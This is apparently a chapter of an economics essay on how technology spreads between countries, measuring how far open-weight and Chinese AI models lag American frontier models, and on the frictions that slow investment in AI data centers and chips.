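The delays have been far longer between countries. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 major technologies, from the spinning spindle to the internet, in 139 countries over 200 years. When they plotted the use of a technology over time, the curve had much the same shape in every country. It lay further to the right where the technology had arrived later, and lower where the country used it less intensively, after allowing for its income. This let them measure when a technology arrived separately from how intensively it was used.

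On average, a technology reached a country 42 years after its invention, and countries outside the West then used it about 47 percent as intensively as Western ones. Over the two centuries the delays became shorter, especially in the countries that had been slowest, but the gap in intensity widened. In 1820 the average Western income was 1.9 times the average elsewhere, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. When Comin and Mestieri put both trends into a growth model, the trends accounted for about three-quarters of that increase. Late arrival explained much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explained the divergence in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri did not try to explain why use had diverged.

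*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), an update for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the data to 31 technologies, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. The averages hardly changed. The mean delay is 41 years, and developing economies use a technology about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones. Delays range from about two years for 4G mobile networks to well over a century for spindles and steamships.

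Fink and colleagues report that delays have fallen from about 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to about 15 years for those invented since 2000. Some of this fall may come from how the data are built, because a network that first opened in 2009 cannot yet have taken 40 years to reach any country, and countries still without it have no delay to measure. Even if the fall is real, it doesn't show that followers are keeping up. In the Nelson–Phelps example, the calendar lag dropped from 20 years to 9 while the follower's relative position got much worse.

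The update also has a more hopeful result for mobile networks. Among inventions made before 1990, developing economies lagged further in using newer technologies. The pattern reverses for the three mobile generations, the only later inventions in the data. Developing economies score 110 percent of the advanced-economy level on 2G, 98 percent on 3G and 135 percent on 4G. But these scores are based on how many people live within range of a network, not how many use it. The scores for cellphones and the internet are 43 and 44 percent. A phone company can cover a region with signal fairly quickly, but what people there do with it still depends on their incomes, skills and equipment.

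### Spread without catch-up

The newest evidence on national incomes seems to favor diffusion, though it shows slow catch-up. In 2021 the economists Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You reported that, without adjusting for differences in schooling or policy, poorer countries had on average grown faster than richer ones since the mid-1990s. Parello and Venturini cite a second 2021 study, by Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian, that put the rate of catch-up at 0.7 percent a year. At that rate, a gap takes 99 years to halve, compared with 35 years at the 2 percent rate that Barro and Sala-i-Martin found among American states.

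Economists disagree about the cause. Kremer, Willis and You emphasize that countries' policies and institutions have become more alike, while Parello and Venturini emphasize the spread of technology. Middle-income countries have grown faster than either rich or poor ones. This fits the idea that the poorest lack the capacity to absorb what others know and the richest have little left to copy. There are other possible explanations, since wars and debt crises also hold back many of the poorest countries.

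To measure how often individual countries move up, Imam and Temple divided countries into four bands by total factor productivity relative to the United States, with the lowest band below 65 percent of the American level. They tracked movements between bands from 1960 to 2015, for a total of 1,097 five-year periods across all countries. A country in the lowest band had an 11.4 percent chance of leaving it within five years, which implies an average stay of about 44 years (5/0.114). The same method gave average stays in the lowest band of 16 years for capital and 32 years for schooling, which suggests that countries acquired machines and education more readily than they learned to use them productively.

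The probability of moving up from the lowest band within five years was 13 percent before 1995 and 9 percent afterwards, as digital technology spread. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of the increase that wider access to technology might have produced. This is consistent with Kremer, Willis and You, because poorer countries can grow faster on average when those in the middle do well, even if the least productive stay where they are.

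The estimated length of these stays depends heavily on the method. When Imam and Temple followed countries over ten-year periods, the average stay in the lowest productivity band fell from 44 years to 30. Total factor productivity is also a residual, so it reflects management, institutions and statistical errors as well as technology. The ranking is more reliable than the durations, since productivity was still the slowest of the three to change when Imam and Temple used the same periods and the same kind of bands for each.

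Countries with below-median human capital, a measure based mainly on schooling, stayed in the lowest band for an estimated average of 79 years, compared with 28 years for those above the median. The difference may reflect the learning rate in the Nelson–Phelps equation, but better-educated countries also tend to be richer and to start closer to the top of the band. Once Imam and Temple allowed for exact starting productivity and income, human capital no longer clearly predicted which countries would leave the band, though it still predicted how fast productivity grew over the next five years. They treat human capital as a marker for a wider set of capabilities and do not claim that schooling by itself causes catch-up.

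Imam and Temple also work out how AI could change this history. If AI made it easier for countries at every level to move up, the average stay in the lowest band would fall from 44 years to about 29. If it helped mainly the countries that already have strong capabilities, the stay would rise to 59 years. These figures are illustrative, because Imam and Temple chose the size of the effect themselves. People everywhere might have access to the same AI systems in both cases, but the outcomes differ because of how much it costs a firm in a poor country to adapt a system to its own language, data and ways of working, and to check the results.

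## How fast AI capability and AI use spread

AI know-how spreads much faster than the older technologies that Comin and Mestieri studied. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best downloadable AI model about three months behind the best one the public could use in any form in early December 2026. AI developers learn from one another through published papers, downloadable models, the outputs of rival models, people who change employers, and the knowledge that something works. Each of these gives followers only part of what they need.

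### What each channel carries

A paper explains an idea but usually leaves out the training data, the failed experiments and many of the small adjustments that made the idea work, so a follower has to rebuild the method with its own engineers and chips. News of a success can help a follower even without a paper. If ten lines of research look equally promising and a rival's new product shows that one of them works, the follower can drop the other nine.

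Open-weight models are more directly useful. Their developers let anyone download the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, so a follower can run the model, alter it or train it further. But the weights do not show how the developer made them. In a September 2026 report, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the full recipe for its training data. Few people could run the largest of these models, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup of at least 64 AI chips for it. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top model on Mozilla's chart.

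Open weights currently transfer little know-how from the United States to China because, as Epoch AI points out, nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight while the leading American ones are closed. The open Chinese models mainly benefit other Chinese companies, developers in third countries, and the Americans.

Distillation works even when the leader keeps its model's weights closed, because the follower only needs to train on that model's answers to a large number of questions. The follower's model learns to behave like the leader's on similar questions, but the follower doesn't get the weights or the data and methods used to produce them. In September 2026, three American security agencies said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models this way, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with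 US* (2026). Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Distillation may be more useful than it used to be. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge amount of text, and in post-training it learns to reason and carry out tasks. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate that post-training took about 5 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55 percent by late 2026. Chinese and American labs already pre-train on largely the same web pages, so the leader's private advantage lies increasingly in post-training. Training on good answers from a finished model can replace some of that work, but not all of it, since Chinese labs still buy specialized training data.

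People carry tacit skill, practical knowledge that nobody writes down, such as when to abandon a failing training run. The founder of Moonshot and the chief AI scientist of Tencent both returned to China from the United States. Qian argues that such cases are exceptions: of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much and have fewer chips to experiment with. The retention figure is good evidence against a mass return, but weaker evidence that little know-how has leaked, because one experienced person can teach a whole team.

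A follower can also build up tacit skill at home. In August 2026, GLM-5.3, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched leading public American models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) suggests the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at its job. Z.ai was founded in 2019 and has worked on this line of models for longer than almost anyone in the industry.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's R1 model is the best-known case of AI diffusion, and several of these channels contributed to it. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that earn a reward. It did not publish the details of the training, and it hid the models' raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek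 released R1 on 20 January 2025. Raschka puts the lag at 130 days, which matches the time between the two releases.

According to its paper on R1, DeepSeek started with V3, a model it had already built, and gave it mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer could check. It rewarded correct answers and did not show the model how to reason. During training, the model began to write longer solutions and revisit its own mistakes. DeepSeek then added some worked examples, mainly to make the reasoning readable, and trained further. OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had the skill and the chips to work out its own version.

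DeepSeek then published the method and the weights, so other developers could catch up even faster. It also found that distillation was far more effective for a small developer than independent learning. A medium-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba solved 47 percent of the problems on a hard mathematics contest after DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning. The same base model solved 73 percent when DeepSeek trained it on answers from R1 instead.

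R1 did not show that a Chinese company had caught up with American companies for a few million dollars. OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, a month before R1 came out. The widely quoted cost of under $6 million covered only V3's final training run, not the earlier research and experiments. It is also unclear how independent the work was. OpenAI said it had seen signs of distillation. DeepSeek's researchers later denied copying OpenAI's reasoning, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained answers that OpenAI's models had written.

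R1 also did not show that a model with good scores would be widely used. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they contrast R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which they consider capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. On their account, open models caught up in economically useful work about a year and a half after R1 became famous for catching up in scores.

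### Measured lags

Researchers have since measured how far behind the followers are, mostly with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Epoch AI's capability index combines many benchmarks. Raschka uses a similar index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), ran nine benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro, including two that DeepSeek could not have trained on. Britain's AI Security Institute tested only hacking skills, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026).

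| Source | Comparison | Lag | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight behind closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months | 3 months from 2023 to October 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese behind American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average | Between 4 and 14 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models, April 2026 | 8 months | 2 months on DeepSeek's own choice of tests |
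| Raschka | Best open-weight behind closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | 64 days when its weights came out |
| The Decoder | Open-weight behind closed models on hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because there is more than one way to match a follower's model to an earlier one by the leader. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so the leader rarely has an earlier model with exactly the same score. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0 in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 in November 2025). It was about eight months behind if matched to GPT-5, and five if matched to Gemini 3 Pro. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, recommends fitting a smooth line to each side's progress and comparing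 the lines, which is close to what CAISI did.

Epoch AI's four-month figure is a low estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. It counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin, and scores on the index are uncertain by several points. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag rises to six months. The average gap of 8 points implies a lag of about seven months, since Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. Much of the apparent conflict between the four-month and eight-month estimates therefore comes from defining the lag differently.

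The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had been released. Epoch AI reports the average lag over every day, which is always larger than the lag counted only on release days.

Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. The Index takes this from Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, and the top models were rated around 1,500. A gap of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, so users would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The percentage itself is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary.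 If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, its predictions of users' preferences would stay the same, but the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent.

### Whether the lags are shrinking

The trend in the lag depends on the measure. The British institute found a shorter lag than in 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open models rose from three months to four. Raschka's count goes up and down without a clear direction. By that count, leading open models were 71 days behind in July 2024, 130 days with R1, 95 with Kimi K3, and 175 with Amazon's Ergo in December 2026.

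Two reports from October 2026 seem to contradict each other. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed US models by 3 percent on the public benchmark LiveBench, a record low, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its main index so that tests with private questions or answers made up 60 percent of it. The revision widened the gap between the best closed and open-weight models from 3 points to 12, with the leader at 58. Tom's Hardware reported that the gap had reached 18 points by late November because Anthropic had released a better model. The second result deserves more weight because a developer cannot prepare for questions it has not seen, although the revision also replaced some tests with harder ones.

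Mozilla made the most optimistic estimate for the followers. It compared models using data on the length of task they complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. In September 2026 open models were 4.4 months behind closed models, but their task length was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy. The wider gaps measured in October and November are also a reason to doubt that both rates will hold.

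### What the scores miss

Easy tests hide differences between models. On three mathematics contests, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro at most 3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored between 96 and 100 percent, leaving almost no room for improvement. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek 44 percent. On a set of abstract puzzles mostly kept from the public, GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent and DeepSeek 46 percent.

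This largely explains why DeepSeek's own tests suggested a lag of two months and CAISI's tests suggested eight. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw any results, which is some evidence against the suspicion that an agency of the leading country's government would choose tests that made a Chinese model look bad. It also got the same score as DeepSeek on a public science benchmark, so it had not simply set the model up badly.

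An eight-month lag can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as examiners do with students and questions. On its scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

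Followers seem to do worst on long or unfamiliar work. The British institute found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short hacking tasks but about seven months behind in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institute treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it had few such simulations. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as drafting short research reports, and none could do the work reliably. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding, while the open-weight models struggled even with those (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

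Distillation would produce this pattern, since a model trained on another model's answers should do well on the kinds of questions its developer asked that model and worse on others. Tuning a model to do well on public tests would also produce it, as would training with less computing power. None of these studies separates the three causes.

Leading companies also have better models than the ones they have released. DeepSeek-V3.2 lagged o3 by about eight months measured from o3's release, but by nearly a year measured from OpenAI's announcement of o3 four months earlier. Followers hold models back too, though the delay can be short for open-weight models. Artificial Analysis had tested Kimi K3.1 Pro at least eight days before the public could download it. If leading companies start keeping their best models for internal research for longer, the lag between public models could shrink while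 the actual lag grows.

### Use of AI

A country can use a lot of AI without building any, and a developer can make an excellent model that earns little. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers access hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware. A year earlier, closed models had taken 96 percent of the revenue there. Some of that revenue may have moved to open models since. But open models can be widely used and still earn little, because they cost much less and developers can give them routine work while paying for closed models where quality matters. OpenRouter's data also leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

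Microsoft estimates AI use in each country mainly from anonymous data from its own software, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. Its January 2026 report estimates that 64 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61 percent in Singapore used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United States ranked 24th, at 28 percent, even though it had the best models.

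The same report's evidence on convergence is mixed. Between the first and second halves of 2025, use rose from 22.9 to 24.7 percent in the richer countries that Microsoft calls the Global North, and from 13.1 to 14.1 percent in the Global South. Microsoft described the divide as widening, and the gap did grow from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points. But use grew by about 8 percent in both groups and the log gap stayed at 0.56, so the poorer countries neither caught up nor fell further behind in relative terms. Half a year is a short time, but capability spread a long way in that period, and there was no sign that use was following it across borders.

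The share of people who use AI will probably converge across countries eventually, because it cannot exceed 100 percent, but how much they use it may not. Microsoft's measure counts an occasional user the same as someone who works with AI all day. Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer to measuring intensity, since it tracks use of the company's Claude models relative to population. Anthropic has found that a country with 1 percent higher income per person uses Claude about 0.7 percent more. In January 2026 it reported that American states with low use were catching up with the others, but that countries with low use were not. Claude is only one product, and Anthropic does not sell it in China, so the Index cannot be used to compare the United States and China. Even so, the lack of convergence in intensity between countries is similar to what Comin and Mestieri found for older technologies.

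### Whether a lead can last

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues against what it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The belief makes sense only if extra speed produces a durable lead, and Abiri, a law professor, argues that AI spreads too easily for that because it is software. His main evidence is the AI Index's finding that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. If rivals catch up within months, a country that drops its safeguards gives up lasting protection and may gain very little.

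The percentages are weak support, for the reason already given, and the gap had not closed by the Index's next figure, which was 2.7 percent. The best reply to Abiri is that the leader keeps improving. Followers have matched one American model after another, usually within a year, but each time the Americans had a better one. A lag of about seven or eight months that lasts for three years is persistent, as the Nelson–Phelps model predicts for a follower that relies mainly on learning from the leader. Qian argues that the underlying causes also favor the United States, because China's large electricity supply, many engineers and abundant data cannot make up for its shortage of advanced chips.

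Qian nevertheless ends up close to Abiri on policy, since both think fear of China is a poor reason to avoid regulation. Abiri thinks no lead will last, while Qian argues that the lead has lasted and that Americans who insist on a still larger one never say how large would be enough. Anthropic's Amodei, whom Qian quotes, thinks the United States can slow down by no more than its lead before unrestrained Chinese projects pull ahead.

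Abiri and his critics are partly talking about different things. The United States may stay eight months ahead for years, yet have each particular capability to itself for only eight months. For some dangers, how long it has sole possession matters more than how long it stays ahead. When open-weight models became able to attack networks as well as closed models had a few months earlier, the British institute warned that defenders had less time to prepare. Who was still ahead made no difference to those defenders. Abiri's argument is weaker where a state could use a few months of sole possession to gain a longer-lasting advantage, such as a faster research program or factories that its rival cannot quickly match.

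## Why capital adjusts slowly, and how slowly in AI

When a state has a powerful technology to itself for a few months, how much it gains in that time is limited by how fast it can build. Economists have studied four main frictions that slow capital adjustment. Investment costs more per unit when a firm hurries, large projects take time however much their owners spend, lenders limit how much they will lend, and specialized equipment loses value when it is put to a different use. Firms also need time to reorganize their work around new equipment, and most of that effort never appears in their accounts as investment.

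A hardware bottleneck limits how much AI anyone can run at a given moment, while friction determines how long it takes and how much it costs to raise that limit. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand in the spring of 2026, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. The shortage was hard to avoid because AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, and they lose money on idle machines if they buy too much.

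Barriers to capital crossing borders are different again, since they affect how much capital a country ends up with more than how fast it gets there. In Sytsma's fast-capital case, each bloc invests until the return on general capital equals its yearly cost R, which is the real interest rate plus depreciation. Capital per person is then

k = (α/R)^(1/(1−α)) X(1 + ηa)

Suppose capital depreciates at 8 percent a year, and the real interest rate is 4 percent for the leader but 6 percent for the follower, because foreign lenders stay away. R, the sum of the two rates, is 12 percent for the leader and 14 percent for the follower. With α at 0.3, the leader has about 25 percent more capital per person and 7 percent more income, even if both have the same technology and deployment. This difference would remain even if both could build new capital instantly.

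In Sytsma's slow-capital case, each bloc saves a fixed share of its income and adds it to its capital. This one rule represents financing limits, organizational friction and cautious investors. In practice, these affect different parts of an AI buildup, and a rich leader can overcome some of them by spending more.

### The cost of building quickly

The economist Fumio Hayashi gave the standard account of hurried investment in 1982. A firm that expands quickly pays overtime, trains people in a rush and disrupts the work it already does. A common formula for the extra cost is

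C = (b/2)(I/K)² K

Here I is the year's investment, K is the capital the firm already has, and b measures how costly it is to invest quickly. For a company with $100 million of capital and a b of 4, investing $10 million in a year adds $2 million in extra cost, while investing $40 million adds $32 million. Spreading the $40 million evenly over four years would cut the extra cost to about $7 million.

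How fast the company expands depends on q, the value of one more unit of installed capital divided by its purchase price. The company keeps investing until the next unit costs as much as it is worth, with the cost of hurrying included:

1 + b(I/K) = q, so I/K = (q − 1)/b

At a q of 1.4, the company's annual investment equals 10 percent of its existing capital. If a new technology raises q to 1.8, the company invests 20 percent. If building faster did not cost more, the company would build everything it wanted at once.

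Hayashi also showed that economists can observe q if markets are competitive and doubling all inputs doubles output. In that case, q equals a company's total market value divided by the replacement cost of its capital. AI companies fit these conditions poorly. Microsoft's share price reflects its software and market power as well as its buildings, so a high ratio does not mean that another data center would be worth more than it costs. The adjustment-cost formula also implies that small investments have almost no adjustment cost, but data centers and chip plants are built in large units.

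AI investment has grown very fast despite the cost of hurrying. In *Follow the CAPEX*, the technology blogger Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Together they expected to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026, about three times what they spent in 2024. In January, they had planned to spend about $640 billion for the year. Some of the increase may be paying for higher prices rather than more machines, which is how the cost of hurrying would appear across a whole industry.

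### Time to build

Buildings take time to construct, even for a company with unlimited money. In Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's 1982 model of the whole economy, a project takes four quarters and uses up resources in each of them, but adds nothing to output until it is complete. A leader's spending can therefore surge for a year or more before its capacity does. Spending can also be misleading in the other direction, because delays can reduce it. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion in October, according to Fitzgerald, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

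Sytsma uses lead times of 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centers and 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip plants. Epoch AI also gives lead times in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covers the largest sites, and in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The article *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* gives lead times for electricity.

| Project | Time | Source |
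|---|---|---|
| Buying AI chips for up to $1 billion | About 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Data center costing about $3 billion | 1 to 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Data center or power plant costing $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years | Epoch AI |
| Data center, from start of construction to 1 gigawatt of power | 1 to 3.6 years | Epoch AI |
| Major upgrade of a chip plant | 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Solar, wind or battery project | About 5 years | *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* |
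| Electricity transmission line | About 10 years | *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* |

The fastest data centers take slightly less time to build than the lower limit of Sytsma's range. The company xAI projected the 12-month figure for Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which by November 2026 was the largest AI data center in the world. Epoch AI's *Data centers buildout speeds* counts from visible land clearing or construction, so it leaves out most of the time spent finding a site, getting permits and arranging power. It also covers only very large American projects, whose owners have strong reasons to pay for speed. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), based on satellite monitoring of 138 American projects, found that build times had shortened by five months, but only for projects that broke ground. Sytsma's upper limit therefore remains plausible for a project that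 gets stuck before construction starts.

Evidence from chip plants supports the lower limit better than the upper one. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC took about two years and eight months to build its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, and start mass production at the end of 2024. Its first Arizona plant took about three and a half years. The American memory maker Micron broke ground in New York State in January 2026 and expected to start production around 2030. Intel began work in Ohio in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that its first plant there would not open until 2030 or 2031, at least eight years after work began. Intel had slowed the work partly to match demand and save money.

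Electricity can take longer than either. The utility AEP Ohio had to pause all new data center connections, partly because data centers can be built so much faster than power lines. Meta was housing some of its chips in Ohio in tents. Many companies avoid the wait by building gas power plants for their data centers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* attributes this partly to how quickly such plants can be built. But the backlog for new gas turbines stretches into the early 2030s, so gas mainly helps companies that have already ordered turbines.

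Long lead times are compatible with fast growth because companies start the next project before they finish the last. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Lead times matter most when something unexpected happens. A company that makes a breakthrough in January can use the data centers already due to open that year, but it cannot add many more before the following year. Lead times also grow with scale. A follower that needs $500 million worth of chips can buy them in about six months, provided a supplier will sell them, while a leader that wants a $20 billion site has to wait two or three years.

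### Limits on borrowing

Lenders can't be sure whether a borrower's project will succeed, so they usually want the borrower to risk some of its own money. Suppose a company has $10 billion and lenders will add $3 for every $1 it puts in, so it can build a $40 billion data center. If it loses half its own money, it can build only a $20 billion one, even though the larger project is as promising as before. Investment may therefore fall sharply when share prices or profits do.

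The largest cloud companies used to avoid this problem by paying for most of their investment out of income, but most of them no longer can. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, and that only Microsoft covered its own spending.

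They have borrowed much of the difference. The Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments came to more than $4 trillion. The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The financing is circular when, for instance, a chipmaker guarantees the debts of companies that buy its chips.

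Lenders and investors are showing some signs of becoming more careful. Some private credit funds, which make loans outside the banking system, have become choosier about data center deals, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). In a November survey that PYMNTS cites, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

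Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) nevertheless concluded in August that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power at the frontier. It used Anthropic as its test case, because the leading AI developers plan infrastructure that costs far more than they earn. This is compatible with the Bank's warning, because lenders who are willing to fund a buildup today can stop quickly if they come to expect less AI revenue. That would hurt an unprofitable developer sooner than it would hurt Microsoft.

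AI borrowing may also slow other investment. The Bank thinks AI's demand for capital may be raising real interest rates worldwide. If so, building a leader's data centers makes it more expensive for everyone, including other firms in its own economy, to finance the general capital that would turn better technology into greater output.

### Moving old capital and replacing it

A leader in a hurry might try to convert capital it already has. *Displaced Capital*, by Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro (2001), measured how much value this can destroy by following equipment from aerospace plants in southern California that closed in the 1990s, when military spending fell after the Cold War. After they allowed for age, the equipment sold for an average of about 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. More specialized machines lost more of their value, and closing the plants and selling the equipment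 took several years. Buyers pay less for used machines because sellers often keep the good ones, but that explains less of the discount here because the plants were selling everything.

AI chips would probably do just as badly if demand for AI collapsed, since they have few other uses and their owners would all be selling at once. Moving them between AI tasks is much easier. A data center serving customers can often run experiments instead. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. A leader could therefore expand its research quickly by taking over chips from other uses, without waiting for new buildings, though it would have to outbid or turn away the current users.

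Long contracts make plans harder to change. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations, according to Fitzgerald. The purchases alone equal more than four years of capital spending at its current rate. These commitments make Alphabet more likely to get its equipment, but they also make it harder to cut back or switch to a different kind.

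Equipment also needs replacing. In its accounts, Alphabet generally assumes servers last six years and data centers last seven to 40 years. If the loss is spread evenly over six years, a server loses about 17 percent of its original value each year. About 65 percent of Alphabet's recent spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment. If the data centers last 20 years on average, the whole mix loses nearly 13 percent of its value in the first year, a little more than the 7 to 12 percent that Sytsma uses for general capital.

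Companies assume different useful lives for their equipment in their accounts. In 2025, Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. A chip's market value depends on what newer chips can do. If new chips offered twice as much computing per dollar every two and a half years, a working older chip would lose about 24 percent of its value a year, or more if it also used more electricity for the same work. A shortage has the opposite effect, because customers who can't get new chips will pay well for old ones. A chip may therefore hold its value for years during a boom and then lose most of it within months.

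AI models may lose value even faster than the chips that run them. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), customers care how a model compares with its rivals, so a model loses value whenever a rival improves. Even a leader soon loses most of the value of its models if it stops investing. This result comes from theory and simulation, but it fits a market in which new models appear every few weeks.

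### Reorganizing the work

New equipment often does little until firms change how they work. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) argued that this effort is a form of investment that official statistics mostly miss. Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns 10 of them to spend a year redesigning its work around AI. The firm sells about 10 percent less, and because the statistics don't count the redesign as output, its measured productivity falls by the same proportion. If the firm later produces 15 percent more than it did before the redesign, the statistics show a sudden gain in efficiency, although part of that gain is a return on the earlier investment. Measured productivity therefore dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

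Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated how much unmeasured investment had accompanied computer hardware and software in the United States. Including it raised the level of total factor productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9 percent above the official figure. But the theory can be used to explain away almost any disappointment, because a technology that will raise productivity in five years and one that never will can produce the same poor figures today.

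Data on individual firms are a better test, because some firms adopted the technology earlier than others. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, looks for the pattern in American manufacturing, using Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable at first, and older firms lost the most. About a third of the losses at older plants came from dropping structured ways of managing production. Firms that adopted AI before 2017 and survived went on to grow faster, but those gains overstate what a typical adopter could expect because they exclude firms that failed. The data also predate ChatGPT. The initial dip may be shallower for office work, because a chatbot needs less installation than a machine-vision system on a production line.

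Most firms are still at an early stage of adopting AI. *AI's Economic Winners*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a late-2025 European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms, in which only 7 percent used AI significantly and 27 percent did not use it at all. The firms most often named a lack of AI skills as the main barrier to wider use, and buying more chips does not remove that barrier.

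### Where the friction falls in the United States and China

The United States has much more AI hardware than China. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States had about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 percent, a ratio of nearly five and a log gap of about 1.5. It also cites a RAND estimate that the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold.

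Analysts usually compare countries' computing power in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The measure leaves out software and how well the chips work together, so it probably overstates the performance of Chinese hardware. China's official total in June 2025 was 788 exaflops (788 billion billion operations a second), or about 800,000 H100s.

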